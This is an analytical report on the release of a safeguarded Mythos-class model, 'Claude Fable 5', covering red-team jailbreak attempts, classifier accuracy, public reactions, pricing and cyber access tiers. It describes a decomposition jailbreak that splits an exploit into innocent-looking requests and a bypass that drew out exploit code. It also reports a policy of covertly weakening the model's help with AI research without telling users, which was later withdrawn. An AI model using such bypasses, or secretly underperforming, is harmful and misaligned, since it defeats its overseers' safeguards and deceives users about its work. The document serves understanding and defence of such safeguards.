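Specialist firms had fewer people but more time for each method. Trajectory Labs, whose Firefox jailbreak took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards, also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none of these worked on other tasks. It spent roughly another five days trying to find a universal jailbreak with a published technique. It did not find one, though it got some answers to single questions. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get the model to create ransomware and failed.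 A third, ALICE, found that the classifiers treated borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not complete any of its tasks. These firms also mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards like those on Fable 5.

AISI, which tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, came closest to a universal jailbreak. It warned that the time it took should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods a lot.

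Anthropic's goal was for the safeguards to survive several days of expert attack, and whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them. AISI got forbidden answers on the first day and partial attacks by about the third, but it had no method for running whole attacks repeatedly. A criminal who wants to attack hundreds of companies needs a reliable method. Partial help may be enough, though, for a skilled attacker who only needs the model for the most difficult step.

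On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By then the public had been able to use the model for only about three days, because Anthropic had suspended it on 12 June. A statement from 1 September is better evidence because it followed two more months of public use. Anthropic had still found no sign of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning one that is broad, powerful, and easy to find and use. But a criminal group with such a method would try to keep it secret, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well Anthropic detects misuse.

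### The bypass that Amazon researchers found

The best-known failure came within days of the launch, when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The classifiers should have blocked those requests.

When Anthropic investigated how much the bypass helped attackers, it found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only reached into the safety margin.

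This is convincing for the flaws in the report, but it is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, since a bypass that works on easy flaws may also work on some difficult ones. Anthropic wrote that the bypass had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it had an interest in that conclusion while its product was suspended.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so it interrupted programmers more.

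The episode showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0 regardless of the other factors. That rule is sensible, but it makes the score depend heavily on comparisons with other models, which Anthropic has mostly run itself so far.

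### How often the safeguards stopped harmless work

Anthropic reported at the launch that, on average, under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. This figure includes justified fallbacks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the classifiers interrupted by mistake.

Almost all of the interrupted sessions were probably harmless, however, because attackers are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the classifiers flag 50,000 (5%) of a million sessions, and that 100 of the million are malicious. Even if the classifiers catch all 100, the other 49,900 flagged sessions, or 99.8%, are harmless. If they miss some attackers, the harmless share is even higher.

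The result doesn't depend much on the number of attackers. With 1,000 malicious sessions instead of 100, at least 98% of the flagged sessions would still be harmless. Better classifiers that flagged only 1% of sessions and still caught all 100 malicious ones would cut the number of harmless sessions that fall back from 49,900 to 9,900, but 99% of the flagged sessions would still be harmless.

A flag is therefore very weak evidence of bad intentions. The classifiers still had some use, since in the first example they stopped every attacker and left 95% of users alone. Anthropic could not reasonably have banned everyone whose request set off a classifier, but passing the request to another model is a much milder response.

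The classifier is supposed to block some harmless requests, such as when a hired security tester asks Fable 5 for an exploit. Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives, so its false-positive figures leave out some of the inconvenience to honest professionals.

The average also hides big differences between users. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist might have met the fallback in most sessions and an accountant in none. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* observed the day after the launch that examples of the cyber and biology filters were already spreading online and that the filters seemed "quite sensitive". The 5% figure came from data collected before most customers had used the model and before Anthropic added the classifier that flagged more ordinary coding.

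### How the safeguards changed after June

Anthropic first reduced the unnecessary blocks in biology. On 7 August it announced a new classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts for comments, created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused.

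This mostly helped some doctors and people with everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said waiting for a more precise classifier before the launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The improvement took about two months, which suggests this estimate was realistic.

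The biggest change for security work came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, when Anthropic let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocked searches in compiled programs, which is how companies usually ship software, because people who search those are more often attackers. Fable 5.1 also blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5 did.

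The distinction is reasonable for commercial software, whose source code outsiders rarely have. It works less well for open-source projects, where attackers can read the code as easily as defenders, and where thousands of the serious flaws from the spring were still unfixed. But blocking these searches on Fable 5.1 alone would have achieved little, because Anthropic already allowed them on Opus 5, and the model underlying Fable 5.1 was no better at them. In a test without safeguards, it found a flaw that crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. It was much better at developing exploits, which Anthropic continued to block. It produced the most serious kind for 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

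The safeguards on Fable 5.1 seem to have held up about as well as those on Fable 5. Anthropic improved its automated attacker test and ran it again on both models, with similar results. It changed some of the tasks, so these results can't be compared with the 5% from June. Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two, both borderline.

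Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and could not get a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got a working exploit by asking Fable 5.1 only for parts that looked harmless and using a less capable model for the parts that would have revealed their purpose. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well without Fable 5.1, but it does not report testing this. Better classifiers may not solve this problem, because each request to Fable 5.1 is harmless by itself. Anthropic might detect the pattern by keeping records of the traffic, but only if enough of the work goes through its models.

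Anthropic reduced blocks again with Fable 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic said that the safeguards were just as robust as before. If so, the classifiers had become more precise, and most of the blocks it removed had not been preventing harm. The drop in blocks alone doesn't establish this, since a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

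In November, Anthropic still sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although it had released stronger Opus models. It may have kept the older model because the newer ones are better at hacking. With safeguards off, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of trials on Anthropic's Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Falling back to an old model gives honest users worse answers, but using the newest would give attackers more help as the Opus models improve.

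## How did people react to the plan?

Some people feared that attackers would benefit before defenders had repaired their software. Others concluded that the April warning had been marketing, while software developers mostly looked forward to a better programming tool. Much of the early commentary assumed that Anthropic would sell Mythos itself, including its hacking skills, which Anthropic had not promised to do. Some of the sharpest criticism came only after the release on 9 June.

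### What people thought Anthropic would release

Within days of the announcement, the technology site TechRound published comments from eleven people, most of them founders or executives and few of them security specialists. TechRound relied on Reuters, which had reported that Anthropic would release its "Mythos model", and most of the eleven responded to that version of the plan. Mohammad Moahid of Zero To Agent wrongly believed that Mythos was an internal name for Opus 4.8. But he also expected the public version to refuse tasks that looked dangerous, which described Claude Fable 5 better than most of the other comments did.

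Curry (2026) was more careful. In *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks*, published by eWeek on 29 May, Curry correctly guessed that Anthropic might offer only some of Mythos's capabilities and choose another name.

This difference affects how much weight the objections deserve. A hospital has good reason to fear a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks, but a version that blocks such requests endangers the hospital only if attackers can get around the blocks.

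### The time defenders needed

Stephanie Herder, an executive at Specific Group, objected to the timing. Herder told TechRound that a system that finds "digital 'unlocked doors' in minutes" could expose hospitals and public services before fixes were ready, because repairs take people, time and money. Sheraz Ali, who runs a digital agency, worried about small businesses with no security staff. Ali mistook Anthropic's 23,000 suspected flaws for 23,000 applications, but the concern doesn't depend on that number.

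Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explained on 8 June why companies are slow to fix flaws even when a patch exists. Security teams often have to test a patch before installing it in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require them to take a system offline. Most attacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched, so a model that quickly turns patches into exploits would make this problem worse.

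In its *Flash Report* (2026), based on information available by 4 June, the security firm ZeroFox expected the main danger to come from established ransomware groups, at least at first. The firm thought using Mythos for a complete attack would still take some technical knowledge, so inexperienced criminals were unlikely to gain much at launch. It also thought networks with several layers of active defence would stop more attacks than weakly defended ones.

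That was less alarming than what the journalist Shakeel Hashim had written in The Guardian in April. He warned that Mythos would put serious attacks within reach of amateurs, in a passage reposted in *Anthropic's Mythos Warning Was Both Responsible* (JL, 2026). The two views can be reconciled. Anthropic's own untrained engineers had obtained a working exploit overnight, but an exploit is only one part of a ransomware attack. Attackers also have to explore the network, spread through it and copy data without being noticed. ZeroFox pointed out that defenders have their best chance of catching intruders during these stages, and expected Mythos-class models to shorten them to hours.

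Gil Geron, head of Orca Security, told TechRound that attackers adopt new tools faster because they have no governance rules or internal controls to slow them down. He was less worried about this release than about companies connecting AI to their data and systems without watching what it does. Orca sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this view, though the view may still be right.

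The best reply to these objections is that maintainers could not have cleared their backlog in a few more weeks, and other developers were catching up in the meantime. In April, the security expert David Lindner predicted that China would have a version of Mythos in five or six months and that an open-source version would follow within a year or two (Fortune, 2026). Z.ai came close to fulfilling both predictions with GLM-5.3 about four months later.

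After the release, Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop questioned whether the public needed a Mythos-class model (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 10 June 2026). Anthropic answered that most of the model's uses had nothing to do with hacking. Dianne Penn, who manages its research products, told CNBC on 9 June that the company wanted to offer the technology with guardrails that let it do "asymmetrically more benefits than harm".

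### Whether outsiders could trust the safeguards

The Croatian technology magazine Bug argued for distrust in *Anthropicov Mythos stiže svima* ("Anthropic's Mythos is coming to everyone"), published on 29 May. It recalled Anthropic's statement that nobody had good enough safeguards, and said the company was now suddenly claiming to have met a standard it had set for itself. Bug objected that Anthropic's judgement rested only on internal tests, and that customers would never know what that standard was.

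Bug was partly unfair, since Anthropic had claimed only "swift progress" and outsiders did test the safeguards before the launch. The complaint about a hidden standard was sound, because Anthropic had published none in advance. But Bug was wrong that the added protection would make almost no difference to users, since Fable 5 passed most hacking requests to a weaker model.

Herder also objected that the public had to trust controls it could not assess, and pointed to reports that outsiders had already used Mythos Preview without permission. According to ZeroFox, members of an online forum had gained access in April, though the firm thought it unlikely that criminals had. Herder saw the incident as a reason for more caution, while Curry mentioned it as a sign that Anthropic could not keep its lead for long and might as well equip more defenders. The incident was a failure to control who could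 use the model, so it is weak evidence about classifiers, which are meant to limit what users can do once they have access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised the most relevant technical doubt, although he did not discuss the plan directly. In a review of the Opus 4.8 system card, he noted that the safeguards had almost eliminated the model's success on hacking tests, but that Anthropic did not appear to have tried to jailbreak the safeguards in those tests. He found the company "rather cavalier" and thought nobody yet had grounds for so much confidence. He also thought it "more than a little nuts" that Anthropic still handled cyber risks outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Including these risks could have given outsiders a written standard for judging the release, but the policy alone would not have prevented a bad decision.

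The doubt was justified for Opus 4.8, whose safeguards Anthropic's own automated attacker often got around. The same attacker rarely succeeded against Fable 5, so the doubt applies much less to the safeguards customers received in June.

ZeroFox expected criminals to keep looking for and sharing new jailbreaks as Anthropic blocked the old ones. It cited an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a state-aligned group used an AI coding agent for 80–90% of the work of attacking about 30 targets. That case shows that capable attackers will put effort into misusing a commercial model, but not how well they would do against Fable 5's stricter safeguards.

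On 10 June Poireault quoted a more sweeping criticism from Andrew Rubin, who heads the security company Illumio. Rubin called the guardrails "an admission" that even the developers didn't fully trust their models, and predicted that attackers would ignore restrictions at the interface and "go straight after the capability itself". He was right that the underlying model could still hack, but customers could reach Fable 5 only through systems that applied Anthropic's safeguards. An attacker would have to steal the model or use another one to avoid them. His argument is much stronger for open-weight models like GLM-5.3.

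At the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that people could use Fable 5 to cause "serious damage" if it had no safeguards. Penn told Reuters that if a college student asked for help finding vulnerabilities in some code, Fable 5 would refuse and Opus 4.8 would answer instead. The student would probably still get help, though from a weaker model, so the restriction was milder than it sounds in CNA's headline for the story, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

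Jonathan Beresford, founder of the education company MathsTutor, told TechRound that for such a release to be acceptable, Anthropic should make it "boring in the operational sense", with documented limits, strong abuse detection and enough openness for serious users to know when not to trust the model. This is more useful than a general call for responsibility, because people can check afterwards whether the company did these things.

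### The charge that the warning was marketing

People had accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its product well before it announced the plan. In April Blake Montgomery of The Guardian compared the company with Apple and argued that withholding a product makes people want it more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing", according to Curry. On 6 May Brian Phillips of The Ringer described the claim "too dangerous to release" as a tactic the AI industry had used before. Naureckas (2026) took up the marketing explanation in *The AI Mythos*, written for FAIR, a group that criticises news coverage.

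Critics could now point both to Anthropic's decision to withhold the model and to its plan to sell it. Bug called the announcement partly an advertisement to investors, noting that it coincided with the funding round and preceded an expected share listing. The consultant Dominik Hörndlein told TechRound that Anthropic had used restricted access to win publicity and make people afraid of missing out, and would now profit from the anticipation. Hörndlein still thought the model was "genuinely capable" and expected it to help fix old flaws.

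On 9 June, the day of the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summed up Anthropic's strategy as "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He noted that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warning, and that the model had stopped being too dangerous just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. He also pointed out that some of the people behind OpenAI's 2019 announcement about GPT-2, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now worked at Anthropic.

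Marcus had been sceptical from the start, and the release confirmed his opinion. In April, he had bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", citing the AI security expert Heidy Khlaaf.

His strongest point is about incentives, since Anthropic gained attention from the warning and stood to gain sales from the release. The lack of a disaster is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic had kept the model from most potential attackers. The link with GPT-2 can support either side, because people who warned about that model in 2019 might have been exaggerating both times, or might have been sincere then and so would probably be cautious about a far more capable model.

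Marcus also wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and pushed the model out. But Anthropic had from the beginning made safeguards the condition for a wide release, so adding them doesn't by itself show that the warning was false. Marcus gave no evidence that the safeguards did little, which he would have needed to show that the condition was only for appearances.

Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News discussed the warning the same day (AbuAssar 2026, *GPT-2*). One thought that caution about GPT-2 had been fair because nobody then knew what good text generators would do to society, but that people understood the effects better by 2026, so declaring Mythos dangerous was a gimmick. Another raised the main difficulty with this criticism by asking what kind of warning from an AI company people would accept as genuine. If they would accept none, we learn nothing about the model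 when they call this one marketing.

Some people suspected hype, so in April Platformer asked security experts for their views, partly because the article's author was engaged to someone who worked at Anthropic. Alex Stamos, then an executive at the security firm Corridor, called Project Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". Jameison O'Reilly, an offensive security expert quoted by The Guardian, said Anthropic was right to take a real development seriously, but thought some of its claims, such as the thousands of zero-days, mattered less in practice than they appeared to.

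In *Claude Mythos*, Jorijn (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with public records shortly after the plan appeared. Anthropic had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Jorijn could trace only about 40 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, and only one credited Glasswing. The comparison was a good idea, but it came too early to settle much because most of the flaws were still private. By November, VulnCheck had traced about eleven times as many published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, still a small fraction of what the company and its partners reported finding.

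Altman's criticism carries somewhat less weight because Anthropic was OpenAI's main rival. He could still have been right about how Anthropic advertised, but OpenAI took precautions with its own cyber models, which suggests the company thought the underlying danger was real.

After the release, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a more balanced version of the charge in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*. He saw an obvious marketing logic in telling people that something is too dangerous for them and handing it over two months later. But he also considered both GPT-2 and Mythos real steps forward, and could not say how much of the companies' behaviour was sincere and how much was theatre. The public evidence probably doesn't settle that question, since a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

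### The people who wanted wider access

Some people welcomed the plan because it might help defenders. Curry suggested that Anthropic wanted developers to be able to spot flaws as easily as attackers. Curry also reported that European finance and government leaders had been among those trying to get access to Mythos. Bug complained that only American companies had received priority access. Those efforts and Bug's complaint were reactions to the restriction on access, but they help explain why people outside the programme might welcome a release to all customers.

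Hörndlein expected open-source projects maintained by one or two people in their spare time to benefit most. A model that searches code by itself could reveal flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Olli Krebs of Incode, an identity verification company, also expected defenders to find and fix flaws faster, but thought attackers would speed up too.

Jorijn objected that finding flaws was no longer the main problem, citing Anthropic's own figures on how few of the reported flaws maintainers had fixed. Hörndlein accepted much of this, and warned that even the best model would produce findings that "sit in a backlog" if organisations had no system for fixing and updating software. Fable 5 also blocked much of the work that these supporters had in mind, so the release gave them less than they had hoped for, at least until Anthropic loosened the restrictions in September.

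Software developers had simpler hopes, which the product was better suited to meet. Ben Rometsch, technology chief at Hoxton Mix, told TechRound that he had not written a line of code by hand in six months and expected Mythos to be an even bigger advance than the models that had made this possible. He also supported the earlier restriction, saying that an immediate release would most likely have "taken down the entire internet". Rometsch said he was not exaggerating, but the outside tests don't support such an extreme prediction.

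David Moosmann, the sole developer of the learning app LearnClash, found the hacking results "properly scary" but cared more about what the model would do for developers like him. An earlier Claude model had needed about five attempts per feature, but Opus 4.7 usually got it right the first time. If Mythos was better still, Moosmann expected to spend less time correcting code and more time designing the software.

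The first reviews suggested that such hopes were reasonable. Willison (2026) used Fable 5 for about five and a half hours on 9 June and called it "something of a beast". But Willison, who had supported the restriction in April, objected to one part of the release, Anthropic's short-lived plan to limit help with some AI research without telling users.

### Support for a release in stages

Many of the people who defended Anthropic in April were defending only the first stage, and someone could agree with them and still think that nine weeks was too short. Schneier on Security called the restriction the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but complained about how little the public had been told. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Mowshowitz presented Project Glasswing as the industry's attempt to solve a problem that the government had failed to prepare for.

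Others described arrangements close to the one Anthropic adopted. Promise Akwaowo, an automation analyst at Royal Mail, told TechRound that companies should not treat access to Mythos like access to an ordinary chatbot, and should give employees different permissions, keep records and require human approval at important points. On 10 June Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7 told Poireault that Fable 5 would become "the everyday workhorse", while Mythos would remain a tool for vetted security teams. McKee wanted Anthropic to keep vetting more teams so that defenders could keep up with attackers. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that Fable 5 did little for defenders, provided that the vetting is quick enough for small organisations to benefit.

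Bruce Schneier doubted that the treatment of any single model mattered much. After the US government intervened in June, he argued in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that the problem was the general growth of AI capabilities, and that a real solution needed collective action that was not possible at the time. In a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), he called Fable "another incremental improvement" and assumed that other leading models were at most a few months behind. He was roughly right about the other models, but a few months can matter if defenders use them well, and Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits was larger than "incremental" suggests.

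The June launch had no stages for ordinary customers. The developer alexcloudstar, in *Claude Fable 5 Is Here*, had singled out the sentence about Mythos-class models as the most interesting part of the Opus 4.8 announcement. On 10 June, the developer noted that the launch had "no waitlist, no staged rollout". Fable 5 reached Anthropic's subscribers, Amazon's cloud service and GitHub's programming assistant on the same day.

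## What did customers receive?

Customers received Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, twelve days after the announcement and within "the coming weeks" Anthropic had forecast. For most work, it was as capable as any model the company had. But only vetted users of Claude Mythos 5 received the hacking ability that had made Mythos famous, and most security professionals could not apply for a Mythos model until October.

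### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Reuters reported that there were about 200 of these organisations, including the US government.

Fable 5 still had cybersecurity capability, because Anthropic had put classifiers around the model instead of removing the skill in training. But a customer who asked for help with hacking normally got an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer. The headline on Reuters' story, as BNN Bloomberg published it, described Fable 5 as Mythos "without cybersecurity capability", which was close to the truth about what customers could use.

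Anthropic could lift the safeguards for one customer and keep them for another, or loosen them later, without training a new model. Anyone who got past the safeguards would have access to the model's full capabilities.

### How far Anthropic kept its promise

In May Anthropic had promised all its customers a class of model with "even higher intelligence than Opus", and in that sense it delivered. Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions that involved no fallback.

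Anthropic had not promised customers Mythos's hacking skills, though anyone who knew the model only from the April headlines might have expected them. Biologists and chemists had more reason to be surprised by the limits on their work, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its May post.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected independent test results showing that the effect of the safeguards depended heavily on the subject. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, scored the model twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and then counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions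 from 93% to 56%.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it handled entirely by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers therefore got a clear improvement on Opus, but on this test they could have done equally well with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

Developers who built Fable 5 into their own software had to set up the fallback to Opus 4.8 themselves. By default, the programming interface (API) responded to a blocked request with a refusal and a reason, so an app without the fallback could fail on a harmless question about chemistry.

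In practice, "all our customers" meant paying customers. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its free plan at launch and still had not added it in December. The 30-day storage rule also deterred some people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's secret questions.

### What it cost

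Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both models. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that it was twice the price of Opus 4.8. A job that used a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $20 with Fable 5, $10 with Opus 4.8 and $50 with Mythos Preview. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Reuters that early customers found Fable 5 cheaper per task because it needed fewer tokens. It would be cheaper than Opus 4.8 only if it used less than half as many tokens.

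API customers could use the model immediately at these prices. Subscribers were supposed to have it at no extra cost until 22 June, but Anthropic suspended both models from 12 June to 1 July, so subscribers got only about three days of the planned two weeks.

When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could again use it at no extra cost, for up to half of their weekly allowance. Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic extended this offer to 12 July just hours before it was due to end. Anthropic later extended it to 19 July.

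From 20 July, Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and of premium seats for teams. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan received a one-time $100 credit, then had to pay for their Fable 5 usage. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thought competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had forced the change, since few people would pay $100 a month for a plan without the company's best model.

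In June Anthropic said it aimed to restore Fable 5 as "a standard part of subscription plans" when it had the capacity. By December it had done this only for the more expensive plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Pro subscribers still had to pay extra to use Fable.

### The hidden limits on AI research

For the first two days, some customers could not tell whether they were getting the model's full ability. Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give weaker help with developing advanced AI models and would not tell users when it did so. The restriction covered work such as designing chips used to train models or building systems that prepare their training data.

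*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at answering these requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. It might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

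Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It said in the system card that it was uncertain how severe this danger was.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on science and technology, called the hidden weakening "shockingly hostile and a terrible look", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Engadget also wrote, incorrectly, that the documentation had not disclosed the restriction. The documentation did disclose it, but few customers would have read that far. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Ball also thought this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

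Ball's complaint about secrecy was justified even though the policy affected only 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who gets a bad answer from a model normally concludes that the idea was poor or the problem too hard. If the model may be deliberately underperforming, the researcher can't draw either conclusion, and anyone working on machine learning had reason to wonder whether the policy was affecting them.

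Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, whereas it could launch a hidden one sooner and target it more narrowly, with very few mistakes. It therefore warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests at first.

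The correction ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, had objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. He thought the leading company would keep advancing and gain more power over the others. *Behold Mythos!*, also in The Batch, compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products.

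The comparison is fair if Anthropic's main motive was to hold back competitors, whom its terms of service already barred from using Claude to develop rival models. It is less fair if faster AI development is as dangerous as Anthropic feared. Even then, Howard's objection is strong, because Anthropic's own research also speeds up AI development.

With Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic also limited some of these abilities during training. Help Net Security reported that the company had held back gains in areas such as language model design, leaving performance roughly level with Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so the limit also applies to vetted customers.

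### Later versions

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September at the same basic price. It charged 75% less for rereading text the model had already processed, which helps customers whose AI agents return to the same material many times. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users had wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

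As of early December, the current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. They cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than before. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reported that the new models were up to 30% faster than the previous versions, but that Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks.

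By then, the Mythos models no longer had a clear lead over Opus in cybersecurity. In a test reported by Help Net Security, Anthropic's models looked for 1,829 publicly known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The two were roughly level on Anthropic's other tests, according to a footnote that Mediasat noticed. Mozilla reported a larger gain over Mythos 5.1, with Mythos 5.2 roughly doubling its results in searches of Firefox. But customers' ability to use Claude for security work now depended more on which safeguards Anthropic had lifted than on whether they used Mythos or Opus.

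### How access to Mythos widened

At first, the only way to get Mythos was to join Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic invited roughly 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in fields with little representation in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the organisations that received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

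On 9 June Anthropic said it would "soon" open a wider programme that security organisations could apply to join. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm that Anthropic left out could have to compete with firms with access to a better model.

Customers with Enterprise plans gained indirect use of Mythos 5 on 21 August, when Anthropic began running its code scanner, Claude Security, on the model. They could scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that this is much less risky than direct access, because an attacker has little chance to steer the model towards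 an exploit.

The wider programme opened on 6 October, almost four months after Anthropic promised it "soon". Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only Opus and Sonnet models, to include Mythos 5.1 and later versions. It also divided the programme into three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
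| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

### Who can use the full cyber capability

Only organisations in the upper two tiers can use Mythos 5.2 to develop exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most in April. Specialized Access is the least restricted tier, and existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for current models. Even in this tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Its classifiers may also block some permitted work by mistake.

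Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out requirements that rise with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. This tier is open to volunteers who maintain open-source software, most of whom had little chance of joining Project Glasswing, but those on the Pro plan have to pay for all their use of Mythos.

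To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show that the company has a serious security programme, that someone in authority approves each test beforehand, and that the team has relevant experience. An outside testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Smaller firms without such evidence need at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and proof of recent work. All organisations in this tier must also confirm that they have controls such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

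Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government. It considers Defense Access sufficient for most organisations that run a power grid or a bank, so running one is not enough by itself to qualify.

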